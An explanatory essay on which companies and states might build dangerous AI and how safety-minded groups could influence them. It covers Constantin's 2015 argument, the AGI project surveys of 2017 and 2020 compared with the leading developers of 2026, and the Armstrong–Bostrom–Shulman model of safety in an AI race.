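# Who might build dangerous AI, and how they might be influenced

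## The question as it was put in 2015

The geopolitical approach to AI risk is to work out which companies and states might build dangerous AI, and then gain influence over what they do. The name goes back to Sarah Constantin's *AI timelines and strategies* (2015), a guest post for AI Impacts, a website on AI forecasting. Constantin asked which major players might create risky strong AI, how anyone could influence them or stop them from producing existential risks, and how safety-minded institutions could gain power over the future of AI. She thought the approach was extremely difficult without knowing who the players would be, and that in 2015 nobody knew.

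### Players, levers and pathways

Strong AI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Philosophers long used the phrase for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, but Constantin meant a level of ability, and in one place she wrote "human-level AI" instead. In his glossary *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI observed that "strong AI" had fallen slightly out of favour while attention had returned to "AGI", artificial general intelligence. Writers use the two terms loosely and often interchangeably.

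An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts anything short of the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk. They add that a diminished future is still different from no future.

A player is a company or state whose own decisions could create or prevent strong AI. The people trying to influence players are mostly safety-minded groups, meaning researchers, donors, founders, staff or campaigners who act mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a long literature review, provides terms for describing how the two relate, namely actors, levers and pathways.

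He defines a key actor as one whose decisions will significantly shape how advanced AI turns out, either directly or by strongly affecting what other actors decide. This is broader than "player", since a chip manufacturer or a standards body can be a key actor even if it could never build strong AI. A lever is something a key actor can do that changes how AI develops. For example, a legislature can pass a law, and a laboratory's board can pause a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A pathway to influence is a way for someone else to affect whether and how the key actor uses its levers. The classification is summarized below.

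| Key actors | Examples | Levers | Pathways for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Baidu Research, Microsoft | Safety tests, limits on access to models, a board's power to pause research | Rules in the company's charter, pressure from staff, regulation |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services | Operating licences, chokepoints in supply, limits built into chips | No separate heading |
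| Industry bodies and researchers | Frontier Model Forum, AI conferences | Codes of conduct, publication norms, temporary moratoria | Ready-made guidelines and tools, stigma against a practice |
| States | United States, China, European Union, Britain | Licensing, bans, liability law, export controls, nationalisation | Advocacy in legislatures, advice to officials, legal scholarship aimed at courts |
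| International and standards bodies | UN agencies, OECD, ISO | Technical standards, treaty talks, inspections | Experts who join the drafting, scientific advisory panels |
| Public, campaigners and media | Human Rights Watch, AlgorithmWatch, film studios | Strikes, lawsuits, whistleblowing, shareholder votes, protest | Work with the organisations that set the campaigning agenda |

The columns overlap. A statute is a lever for a legislature, and it is also a pathway to a laboratory for a campaigner who wants that laboratory to behave differently. The distinction is still useful because an attempt at influence can fail in two ways. A donor may have a sympathetic contact on a board that has no power to stop anything, or the board may have the power but nobody outside can get it to act.

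Eight years after Constantin's post, Maas's systematic list of developers still ended with an unnamed entry for future frontier laboratories, "currently not known". *Framing AI strategy*, an essay on how to make strategic plans, offers a way to plan despite this gap, which is to start with the decisions that matter and work back to whoever will face them. This at least doesn't require naming the actors at the outset. The essay describes the usual order as picking actors one might affect, then working out which moves are open to them, which of those moves would help, what the actors themselves stand to gain, and how to persuade them.

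### Why the builder probably did not exist yet

Constantin began by supposing that a basic research programme on AI safety takes 10 to 20 years. If strong AI arrives in 10 years, she wrote, the research is relatively pointless. If it is more than 100 years away, the research can wait. If it is around 50 years away, it is a good idea to start. Her reasoning is rough, because she gives little credit to a half-finished programme, and a programme that took only 10 years would finish just as strong AI arrived. But it does show that choosing a strategy requires some guess at when strong AI will arrive.

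Funding for AI and progress in it have risen and fallen since the 1960s, with roughly 15 years between booms by Constantin's account. Each boom relied on a few techniques. The 1970s boom used "good old-fashioned AI", programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules. The 1980s boom used neural networks and expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. These techniques raised hopes of strong AI, but when they reached their limits, funders and investors withdrew, and a lean period known as an AI winter followed. The 2015 boom relied mainly on massively parallel computing and machine learning, especially deep neural networks, and she saw no reason to expect it to end differently.

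Winters matter to her argument because institutions and skills disappear during them. A leading university can last for centuries, but she reckoned that an innovative company is at its peak for only a decade or so, and nobody in 2015 was looking to the expert-systems firms of the 1980s for guidance. If Google were to dominate for fifty years, a "Pax Googleiana", it might make sense for people who worry about AI safety to work there, but she doubted this would happen, given the history of the technology industry.

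Most surveys of AI researchers at the time put strong AI in the middle or late 21st century. Constantin assumed that strong AI in the 2020s was vanishingly unlikely, and acknowledged that this was more conservative than most of the surveys, though perhaps closer to what mainstream computer scientists believed. On that assumption, there would be at least one more AI winter first, and the field would need one or more jumps in innovation to reach human level. Given how long companies usually last, the eventual builder would probably be an institution that did not exist yet.

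The inference holds only if strong AI is far off and leading companies are short-lived. A toy calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading company has a 10% chance each year of losing its lead for good. Its chance of still leading is then about 59% after 5 years, 35% after 10, 4% after 30 and 0.5% after 50. At that rate, someone who accepts everything Constantin wrote about corporate decay but expects strong AI in five years should conclude that the current leader is more likely than not to build it. Leading companies can also change without an AI winter. OpenAI and Anthropic, both among the leading developers on Maas's 2023 list, did not exist when Constantin wrote, and both were founded during the boom.

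Constantin thought that if the builder is unknown, people concerned about safety should do basic research first. A long delay would leave time to develop some theory of how superintelligent systems (systems well beyond human ability) would behave, and an AI winter would be good news if that research could continue while the rest of AI stalled. She saw no urgent need to halt work on "narrow AI", systems built for particular tasks, because she thought the narrow AI of her day was almost certainly harmless.

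The rest of her answer was about sending a message to the future, since the people who decide about strong AI might still be students in 2015, or unborn. She asked readers to imagine someone in 1965 trying to shape the AI of 2015 through laws or the policies of leading corporations. That effort might have had no lasting effect, though she said the question deserved historical investigation. A speculative thinker in 1895 hoping to influence the world of 1945 would have been in an even worse position. Textbooks might succeed where corporate policy would not, by teaching the concerns of 2015 to computer science students in 2050 as part of their subject. But the people building AI in 2050 might not be computer science students, or students of any kind, so the ideas would have to be passed on in several ways, including through new institutions made to last.

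This plan is coherent but weak, because reading a textbook doesn't commit anyone to anything. Constantin argued that it would still be worth having if the danger never came, since a society benefits from people and institutions that can take a theoretical consideration seriously and act on it.

### Centralized and decentralized futures

In her account, the content of the message depends on how innovation in AI is distributed. In a centralized future, a small number of people, perhaps researchers themselves, contribute most of it. Nobody can name these people in advance, so influencing them means teaching the brightest young people the habit of reasoning from abstract ideas to drastic practical consequences. Her model was the physicists who discovered quantum mechanics, who understood what an atomic bomb would mean and made decisions accordingly.

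That example is less reassuring than she suggested. Maas's review lists the physicist Leo Szilard's early warning about nuclear weapons as a success of foresight. It also lists the Manhattan Project, spurred by a letter from Einstein, as an example of the risk that a possibly mistaken belief that a rival is already racing will start a race. Scientists who understand the stakes may hold back, or they may decide that their own side should get there first.

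In a decentralized future, many institutions contribute to progress, so no small group is worth trying to win over. The task is to find out which engineering practices are dangerous and set industry-wide standards that avoid them, perhaps through new safety organizations. Constantin wanted to know which precautions make harmful strong AI less likely at the margin, and which of those cost least and are most compatible with a technology company's need for profit and performance. Voluntary standards like these have a mixed record. Maas cites aviation, where firms competed to be safer. He also cites two efforts that failed: Do Not Track, a scheme for web browsers to ask sites not to track their users, and requests by the Australian, American and British governments for companies to volunteer data on nanotechnology.

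Constantin argued that basic research should come before either strategy, because in 2015 nobody could say which kinds of progress in AI were dangerous, if any were. Until someone could, teachers would not know what to warn students about, and standards bodies would not know what to forbid.

Her two futures leave a gap between them, where a handful of very large companies do most of the work. Such a field is centralized in the sense that few institutions make the decisions, but no small circle of researchers controls it, and industry standards would bind the companies only as far as they allowed. The identity of the players matters a great deal in this case, which her scheme covers least well.

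### Two replies

Two readers posted substantial comments under the article, and both pulled against its conclusion that influencing the current leaders "is not particularly important".

One commenter took climate change as a model, where policymakers have been more of a bottleneck than scientists. Even a near-consensus among scientists would not stop a minority from building unsafe AI without strong regulation. Policy is also slow, and the commenter cited the UN's development goals and the Kyoto Protocol as commitments that had to be set long in advance. States are easier to bring into negotiations early, since a state that already sees itself as the likely winner of an AI arms race has little reason to push for international rules. The commenter expected AI companies to lobby governments when they came to write rules in, say, 2025. By then the companies would be richer and better connected,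 so the time to win them over was while they were small. The commenter's plan was to influence DeepMind now, keep its support for ten years, approach policymakers without a big lobby in opposition, set international goals early, and slowly turn those goals into policies.

The chain avoids part of Constantin's objection because it could work even if DeepMind never builds strong AI. DeepMind only has to survive as a company that governments listen to, which in Maas's terms makes it a key actor through its effect on others. The reasoning is long and speculative, as the commenter admitted. Four steps with even odds each would all succeed about one time in sixteen. The chain depends most on the assumption that a company that is friendly to regulation when small will still be friendly when regulation would cost it real money.

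The other commenter accepted Constantin's conditional reasoning but objected to betting on a single future. He argued that how much attention a scenario deserves depends on both its likelihood and how much people can influence it. If strong AI comes soon, only people working now can do anything about it, so they should hedge towards early arrival even if they think it quite unlikely. He linked to "some very crude models" of his own, which appear in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

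Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with the same amount aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out ("later"). The value of the work is the probability of facing that scenario times the probability that the extra work solves the problem. Because nobody has much idea how hard the problem is, he took the chance of success to grow with the logarithm of total effort, so that going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more unit of work is then worth something proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the deadline. With an early deadline x is small, and each unit counts for more. Comparing the two scenarios gives

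v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done today will turn out to be, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Colleagues at the institute supplied guesses. The median guesses were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. Early arrival was between four and five times less likely on these figures, yet work on it was worth around three times as much.

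The result assumes that work today does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite extreme, with every contribution growing exponentially as it attracts people to the field. The deadline then no longer matters, and the value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one is the ratio of their probabilities times the ratio of work already done on each problem, which is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude and that early scenarios probably deserved somewhat more attention than they were getting.

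The numbers come from eight guesses for the probabilities and five for each of the other quantities, and these guesses vary widely. Multiplying all the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different colleague's estimates might reverse the conclusion. Even so, a low probability of early arrival is not by itself a reason to ignore the possibility.

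He was writing more about research than about companies, but one of his reasons also applies directly to companies. He called it nearsightedness, meaning that people have a better idea of what will be useful in scenarios close at hand. If strong AI comes soon, the players will largely be those already active, and Constantin's difficulty mostly goes away. Hedging towards early arrival therefore also means putting more effort into courting known companies.

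A decade later, the research organisation Forethought accepted the link between early arrival and today's leaders but disputed the general hedge. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it calls a rough research note, covers three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the earliest, one of the current American front-runners very likely builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. By 2035 another company or a government project may plausibly have overtaken them, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Investing in the current front-runners therefore pays best if transformative AI comes soon. The point is mainly about investment, but it also applies to efforts to change how those companies behave.

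Forethought argued against the hedge because later arrival gives safety-minded people time to gather money, recruits and understanding. It estimated that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. It also estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, partly because a slower transition is less likely to lead to extreme concentration of power. At the upper end of that estimate, somebody who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, but thought donors probably could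 not, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry.

### A worked example

None of these writers calculated which players to try to influence, but their considerations suggest a formula. The value of trying to influence a player is the chance that it builds strong AI, times how much outsiders can change its behavior, times how much that change lowers the risk. All the numbers in the example below are invented, and only the comparisons matter.

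Suppose a safety-minded group can afford only one project. One laboratory leads today, but each year it has a 10% chance of permanently losing its lead to a company that doesn't exist yet. Strong AI will arrive in either 5 or 30 years. The current leader has about a 60% chance of being the one to build it if it arrives in 5 years, and a 4% chance if it arrives in 30. If the group builds a relationship with this laboratory, it has a 10% chance of changing the laboratory's safety practices. The group can't meet the unknown successor, so it can only write textbooks and train students who might end up working there, which gives it a 1% chance of changing the successor's practices. Better practices at whichever company builds strong AI lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

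The remaining option is a measure that applies to whoever builds the AI, such as a licensing law or controls on the supply of advanced chips. The group has a 3% chance of bringing it about. It would lower the risk by only 5 points, because a general rule is less suited to any particular laboratory.

| Project | Strong AI in 5 years | Strong AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Court the known laboratory | 60% × 10% × 10 points = 0.60 points | 4% × 10% × 10 points = 0.04 points |
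| Prepare the unknown successor | 40% × 1% × 10 points = 0.04 points | 96% × 1% × 10 points = 0.10 points |
| Win a measure that binds both | 100% × 3% × 5 points = 0.15 points | 100% × 3% × 5 points = 0.15 points |

If strong AI is 30 years away, Constantin's advice holds, because teaching people who may one day work for the successor is worth more than twice as much as courting the current leader. If it is 5 years away, courting the leader is worth fifteen times as much as teaching. A group that does not know which case it is in can weight the columns by their probability, and the result supports the hedging argument. Courting the leader becomes worth more than teaching once the chance of early arrival passes about 9%, and worth more than the binding measure once it passes about 20%. The binding measure has the same value in both columns because a general rule applies no matter who the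 builder is.

Multiplying the three factors treats them as more independent than they are. If the laboratory has a close rival that takes no precautions, the rival may build strong AI soon afterwards, and courting the laboratory might save only 2 points instead of 10. The value of courting in the early case then falls to 0.12 points, below that of the binding measure. Turchin and Denkenberger make a general version of this objection. They call a solution local if it affects only one AI and global if it affects any AI in the world, and they argue that a local solution that nobody can apply globally will not change the course of history, because other AIs will follow with different properties. They also say that a global solution such as restricting the inputs to AI would need a degree of international coordination that does not exist. The 3% in the example already allows for the difficulty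 of getting that coordination, and a reader who thinks 3% is far too high for any group of outsiders can reduce the figure in the bottom row accordingly.

The more likely a company is to build strong AI, the harder it probably is to influence. The commenter who wanted to reach DeepMind early was relying on this, since a small company needs outside support more. By the time a company is the obvious favourite, it has investors, lawyers and competitors to attend to. The example assumed a company with a 60% chance of building strong AI and a one in ten chance of listening, and a real group may not find one. Courting a company may also not help at all, because the money or talent a group brings to a laboratory in exchange for a hearing can bring strong AI closer, in which case the last factor in the product may be negative.

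## Early lists of who would build strong AI, and whom they missed

Constantin wrote in 2015 that nobody knew who the players would be, but people were already listing candidates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, did so in a set of slides called *Presentation on AI Risk Status*. The slides are undated, but they describe a laboratory announced in December 2013 as new. They list Google, which had just bought DeepMind, along with IBM, Facebook, and two projects to simulate a brain on a computer, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain.

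The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first attempt at a complete list of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries. Both surveys defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. This is a little broader than strong AI, because a system can be general without being very capable.

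### How the surveys found and sorted projects

Baum searched eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 earlier technical surveys, two online lists and the web. The 2020 survey added Crunchbase (a database of start-ups), GitHub (a site where programmers publish code) and suggestions from readers. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even if it had since closed.

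The new search methods changed the count more than the passage of time did. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been running in 2017, but Baum had not found them. Another had been active in 2017 but had since stopped. The 2017 count should therefore have been at least 70. The first list had missed more than a third of those projects, nearly all of them small.

Fitzgerald and colleagues described each project by seven attributes, using only what they could find in public.

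| Attribute | What counted | The 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the project's leaders were | 32 in the United States, 5 in China, 4 in Britain, the rest scattered or unknown |
| Type of institution | The body that housed the project (some had two) | 39 private companies, 15 universities, 6 listed companies, 6 non-profits, 3 government bodies, 7 with no institution |
| Stated goal | Explicit statements by the project (some gave several) | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 gave none |
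| Attention to safety | Dedicated work, acknowledgement or dismissal | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unclear |
| Military ties | Any military funding or collaboration | 9 with ties, 2 without, 61 unclear |
| Open code | Whether outsiders could get the source code | 33 published some, 5 gave it on request, 34 did neither |
| Size | Mainly full-time staff | 4 large, 2 medium-large, 13 medium, 23 small-medium, 30 small |

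Some of these entries deserve little weight. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The safety ratings were also sometimes generous, resting on claims that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge, counted as active on safety because its commercial partner said on its website that the software gave logical justifications for its conclusions. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company, got the same rating for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable.

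The military entries were mostly American university groups with defence research grants. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that a serious military programme might well be secret.

Experts surveyed at a 2009 conference on AGI did not agree on which type of institution would be the most dangerous builder. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the questionnaire, in which they estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test) came from an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company.

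### Whom the authors wanted to engage

The surveys were meant to help people who wanted to make a difference, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told its newsletter readers that the first one contained essentially what they needed to know to do so. Baum based his advice on where the projects were. Most, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or allied countries, so a small group of friendly governments could in principle regulate most of the field. Many were at universities, where review boards could assess risky AI research much as they already assess research on human subjects.

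By 2020 the list had more private companies than universities, partly because so many companies were found through Crunchbase. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore put more weight on corporate governance, including pressure from employees, and on companies' financial incentives. They suggested that policymakers might do best to focus on the larger projects, and that governments would matter mostly as regulators because they were not running large AGI projects themselves. Published source code complicated any such policy because anyone anywhere could use it.

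They also saw some grounds for cooperation, because the projects seemed to form a community that was at least partly working together. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University had taken leave from his own project on the list to work at DeepMind, and six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence also operated in the United States.

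Both surveys relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they presented their totals as lower bounds. Six of the projects active in 2017 were not publicly visible that year, some perhaps because they were deliberately working in secret. Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about six more were not visible in 2020. They also left out 39 projects that used words like "superintelligence" in their profiles but showed little or no sign of working on it.

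A larger gap arose because the 2020 survey excluded projects that only did deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these projects to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The survey acknowledged that if deep learning could, the field would look substantially different from how the survey described it.

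### The lists against the leading developers of 2026

Deep learning produced the leading systems of 2026. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. Published comparisons on the index in September 2026 covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba also train large general-purpose models, and adding them gives a list of ten. The last places on the list are a matter of judgement, but swapping one or two companies would make little difference.

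| Developer | Start of the firm | Start of its present AI laboratory or model line | On the 2017 list | On the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1999 | Qwen models, 2023 | No | No |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Same | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Same | No | No |
| Google | 1998 | DeepMind, 2010; joined with Google Brain in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | Superintelligence Labs, 2025; an earlier laboratory dates from 2013 | One project | One project |
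| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Same | No | No |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Same | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 2023 | Same | No | No |
| Xiaomi | 2010 | MiMo models, 2025 | No | No |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Same | No | No |

Four of the ten firms existed in August 2015, when Constantin's article appeared: Alibaba, Google, Meta (then Facebook) and Xiaomi. Counting current owners would add SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and has since absorbed xAI. DeepMind is the only laboratory from before August 2015 that is still the core of its company's AI effort, and it has been through a merger. Meta's could also count, but only if its 2013 and 2025 laboratories are treated as one.

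Each survey listed three of the ten developers, though counting Meta is generous, because its only listed project was CommAI, a medium-sized effort at Facebook AI Research to develop general-purpose assistants. Of the seven developers missing from the 2020 list, four did not exist yet. The others were Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fitzgerald and colleagues had looked carefully at Alibaba and found no AGI project there. That may well have been correct in 2020, but a company with enough money and engineers can start one at any time.

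They had also looked at Google Brain, Google's other large AI group, but left it off the list because it focused on narrow AI. In 2017 researchers at Google, several of them in Google Brain, had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Because the survey was designed to find groups aiming at AGI, it missed a group that was making the crucial advance while working on machine translation.

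The lists were more useful to someone who followed the advice about size. Only three of the 72 projects belong to a leading developer of 2026, but the four that the authors rated as large were Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI. A safety-minded group that approached only those four would have reached two of the most important laboratories of the next six years. The slides from around 2014 do about as well, with Google and Facebook among the five names.

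### New companies without a winter

Constantin expected that an institution that did not yet exist would probably build strong AI. Nobody can check this until somebody builds it, but the prediction has held up well so far, since six of the ten leading firms in 2026 are younger than her article. Her reasoning has not held up, because she expected at least one AI winter to come first and displace the leaders of the day, and none came. The boom that was under way in 2015 has continued for more than a decade, using the techniques she named, neural networks and massively parallel computing, on a far larger scale.

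Capability also rose much faster than she assumed. She treated strong AI in the 2020s as vanishingly unlikely. People still dispute whether any system of 2026 counts as strong AI, but a single model can now hold conversations, write working software and help prove new mathematical results. It no longer looks reasonable to treat the chance of strong AI in the near term as negligible.

The new companies appeared because the boom attracted money and talented staff, some of whom left to start their own laboratories. She thought the critical decision-makers might be people who were just starting their careers in 2015 or not yet born. OpenAI was announced less than four months after her article, and the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were already working in technology by then. Several of them knew people who worried about AI risk. It would have been easier to guess these founders than their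 institutions, which changes what her prediction implies for strategy.

Her other premise was that innovative companies stay at their peak for only about a decade. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied something close to this using more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales under its own name. About half of any group of listed companies disappeared within roughly ten years, whatever their line of business. The risk of disappearing in a given year was about the same for old companies as for young ones.

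The estimated half-life depends on how one treats companies that were still alive at the end of the period. Daepp and colleagues got about seven years when they counted only companies that were born and died within the period, which is too short because it leaves out the survivors. Including them gave a death rate of about 5.8% a year, or a half-life of 12 years.

The AGI projects disappeared at a similar rate. Of the 70 that Fitzgerald and colleagues traced to 2017, 57 were still active in 2020, a loss of about 6.6% a year and a half-life of ten years. The match is partly luck, since a lenient definition of "active" lowers the measured rate, and many of the projects were one professor's research group, several of which ended when the professor moved or retired.

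None of this shows that Google was likely to fade by 2026. The most common cause of death in the company data was a merger or acquisition, at 45%, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8%. A laboratory bought by a larger company may keep working with the same people and more money, as DeepMind did. The figures are also averages over companies of every size. Google, IBM and Facebook, the three listed companies on the slides from around 2014, all survived the next 12 years, which had about a one in eight chance of happening at the average death rate. Three companies are a very small sample, but their survival fits the common suspicion that very large companies last longer.

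The mortality figures also don't measure how long a company remains a leader, which was the subject of Constantin's claim. A company can survive without leading. IBM is still a large company but is not on the list of ten. Uber closed its AI laboratory in 2020, the year it appeared in the survey, and stayed in business.

*On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) reports that early-stage companies seem to have become more likely to die over time, perhaps because starting one now takes so little capital. Frontier laboratories are an exception, because they need enormous amounts from the beginning. Daepp and colleagues found that companies new to the stock market died less often than expected in their first few years. Earlier research on German businesses had attributed this pattern to the money a company starts with. A laboratory that raises billions before it has a product has a great deal of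 this protection.

### DeepSeek and xAI

Both laboratories started in 2023, three years after the last survey, and by early 2025 both had models nearly as capable as the best, though they had developed them in quite different ways.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade and had already bought thousands of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with High-Flyer's money. Eighteen months later, in January 2025, the company released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and published its weights. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on tests of mathematics and programming. A survey repeated every three years could have missed the company's entire rise.

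Any safety-minded group would have struggled to influence DeepSeek during those months. Its owner, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, funded it from trading profits, so nobody could get a hearing by offering money. No safety organisation is publicly known to have had a board seat, a stake or a formal advisory role there. DeepSeek was also in China, while most of these groups were in America and Britain. An outsider in 2022 would have had to guess that the hedge fund was worth getting to know.

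xAI was the opposite case, because its founder had been talking about AI risk for years. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he registered xAI as a company in the same month. Investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital put $6 billion into it in May 2024, and a further round that December raised another $6 billion. The money helped to pay for a very large data centre in Memphis, and Grok 3, released in February 2025, was competitive with the best models of its day.

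Safety-minded people had access to xAI from the beginning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, became an adviser for a salary of one dollar. It is hard to see what this changed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that other leading laboratories usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI published one the next month. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have behaved worse without Hendrycks, but his role was only advisory, and Musk kept the decisions about what to release and when.

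A list of likely builders would not have helped with DeepSeek or xAI. DeepSeek was too obscure to appear on one until it had almost caught up with the leading developers. The right people were in touch with xAI's founder before the company existed, but he entered the race anyway.

### Why more players can mean less safety

Each newcomer adds a competitor, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how that affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with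 probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 2, the largest possible gap in skill counts twice as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

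Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. At a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

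risk = 1 − µ/(en), falling to zero once µ reaches en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams can afford to be more careful. The equilibrium level of safety is x/k, where k = en − e + 1, and teams with x above k take every precaution. Averaging over the possible winners gives

risk = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. It stops finding this worthwhile when the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader settles there, or at complete safety if the gap is larger than e. This gives

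risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, with an extra term of (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

Putting numbers into these formulas, with enmity at its maximum of 1, gives the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
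| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and in the top row with µ = 2 it rises from nothing to 60%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

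The paper calls the effect of knowledge surprising. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. At maximum enmity, it is higher when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and close races are much more common than races in which every team is weak. When the teams are less hostile, the order of these last two conditions can reverse. With e at 0.5, µ at 1 and two teams, the risk is 56% if they know only their own capability and 42% if they know both.

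These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, teams that are all equally hostile to each other, and precautions that always slow a team down. A laboratory whose customers or government reward it for being careful would have less reason to cut corners than the teams in the model. The starting assumption of complete ignorance is also dated. In 2013 the authors could defend it by saying that organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Laboratories now constantly measure their models against their own earlier ones and everyone else's.

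### Should anyone publish a list of players?

The two surveys revealed little of the information that does harm in the model. They recorded names, places, goals and staff numbers, and Fitzgerald and colleagues said that size was only a rough and possibly misleading guide to capability. But they also called for research on capability itself, partly because a cluster of similarly able projects could start a risky race. Publishing that research would show the projects in such a cluster how close they were, and a leader in the model takes the most risks when it knows its rivals are close.

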